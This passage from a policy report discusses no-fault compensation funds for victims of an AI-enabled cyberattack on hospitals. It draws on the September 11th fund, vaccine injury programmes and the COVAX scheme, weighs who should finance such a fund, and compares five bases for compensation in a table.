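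The government appointed Feinberg to run the fund nine years before he took on BP's. *Final Report of the Special Master* (Feinberg, Biros and colleagues, 2004) reports that the fund paid about $7.05 billion to the families of 2,880 people who died and to 2,680 injured people. Some 97 per cent of the bereaved families took part. The fund set no maximum award but deducted life insurance and similar payments, as the Congressional Research Service's *The September 11th Victim Compensation Fund (VCF)* explains.

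Because awards depended partly on lost income, a banker's family could receive several times as much as a firefighter's. The Los Angeles Times article *Sept. 11 Victims Fund Is Declared an Overall Success* (2004) reports that Feinberg thought paying everybody the same amount might have caused less controversy. The UNCC had done this for people who fled Kuwait, and equal payments would be faster for a very large number of claims.

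Causation still had to be settled even though fault did not. Congress reopened the fund in 2011, largely for people who had become ill after breathing the dust, which meant deciding which illnesses qualified. Newsday's *September 11th Victim Compensation Fund decided more claims* (2024) reports that the fund has since awarded $12.8 billion to more than 56,600 claimants, which is far more than the first fund paid.

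Vaccine injury programmes presume causation. The American programme, which is funded by a tax on each dose, has a table of injuries and time limits, and claimants who meet its terms usually do not have to prove that the vaccine caused their injury. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) cites estimates that about 85 per cent of the programme's money reaches victims, compared with roughly half in ordinary litigation. An AI fund could use a similar table. For example, it could pay a fixed sum per bed to any hospital whose systems failed within 48 hours of the attack and whose logs contained a listed sign of intrusion.

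Such a fund can also work across borders. During the pandemic, a no-fault scheme covered people in poorer countries who had serious reactions to vaccines from the international programme COVAX. Tran notes that it covered people in conflict zones and in states with weak courts. Erdélyi and Erdélyi (2021), in *The AI Liability Puzzle and a Fund-Based Work-Around*, proposed a fund for AI because they thought existing law could not reliably assign responsibility for AI systems. In 2026 Tran combined pooled funds with strict liability, channelling and international risk-sharing.

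Tran finds that many scholars accept the case for compensation without fault, and that the main dispute is about who should finance it. Vaccines protect everybody, so taxpayers have a reason to share the cost when one goes wrong. AI developers work mostly for profit, and if the public paid for their accidents, they would keep the gains and pass on the losses. American taxpayers were also willing to pay for the harm from an attack on their own country, but they might be less willing to pay for hospitals in the other thirty-nine countries.

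A levy on developers would be fairer, but it would take a long time to raise enough. If the industry earned $200 billion a year and paid 1 per cent of it into a fund, the fund would take fifty years to collect $100 billion. It would have to borrow, or begin with government money and repay it later. A flat levy would also charge careful and careless developers the same rate, so it would not by itself encourage care.

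The fund could avoid some of this by paying victims first and taking over their claims. It could then sue A, or negotiate with A's home state, using the best forensic evidence and without making any hospital wait. All the common questions would still have to be answered then, but one well-financed claimant would argue them instead of thousands of poor ones. This seems the most promising arrangement when the attackers are unknown, since every approach that needs a culprit may fail.

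The fund would still have to define the event it covered. If its rules required proof that an AI system had caused the damage, a hospital might lose its claim because the attacker had wiped the server that held the evidence. Rules that covered any cyberattack above a certain size would avoid that dispute, but AI developers would object to paying for attacks in which their products had played no part.

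The five approaches settle different parts of the problem before anyone examines an individual claim.

| Basis for compensation | What it settles for all claims | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance by agreement (Germany, Canada) | That the accepting party must pay for its own acts or for a named company's, without further argument about breach or defences | Whether it or the company did a disputed act, which losses followed, and how much they are worth |
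| The claims body's own finding (Eritrea and Ethiopia) | Nothing at the start, but potentially all five common questions after a first round of hearings | How far liability extends, the cause and value of each loss, and whether the parties will pay |
| An earlier court judgment (Congo v. Uganda) | What happened, who did it, whether it was the state's act, and whether it was unlawful | The cause and value of each loss, often after much of the evidence has gone |
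| Liability fixed in advance (nuclear plants, space objects) | Which kind of party must pay, without proof of fault and with few defences | Whose plant, satellite or model was involved, what counts as damage, and the cause and value of each loss |
| Payment without a finding (September 11th fund) | That victims need not prove who was responsible or whether anyone broke the law | Which event and losses qualify, how much each victim receives, and who finances the fund |
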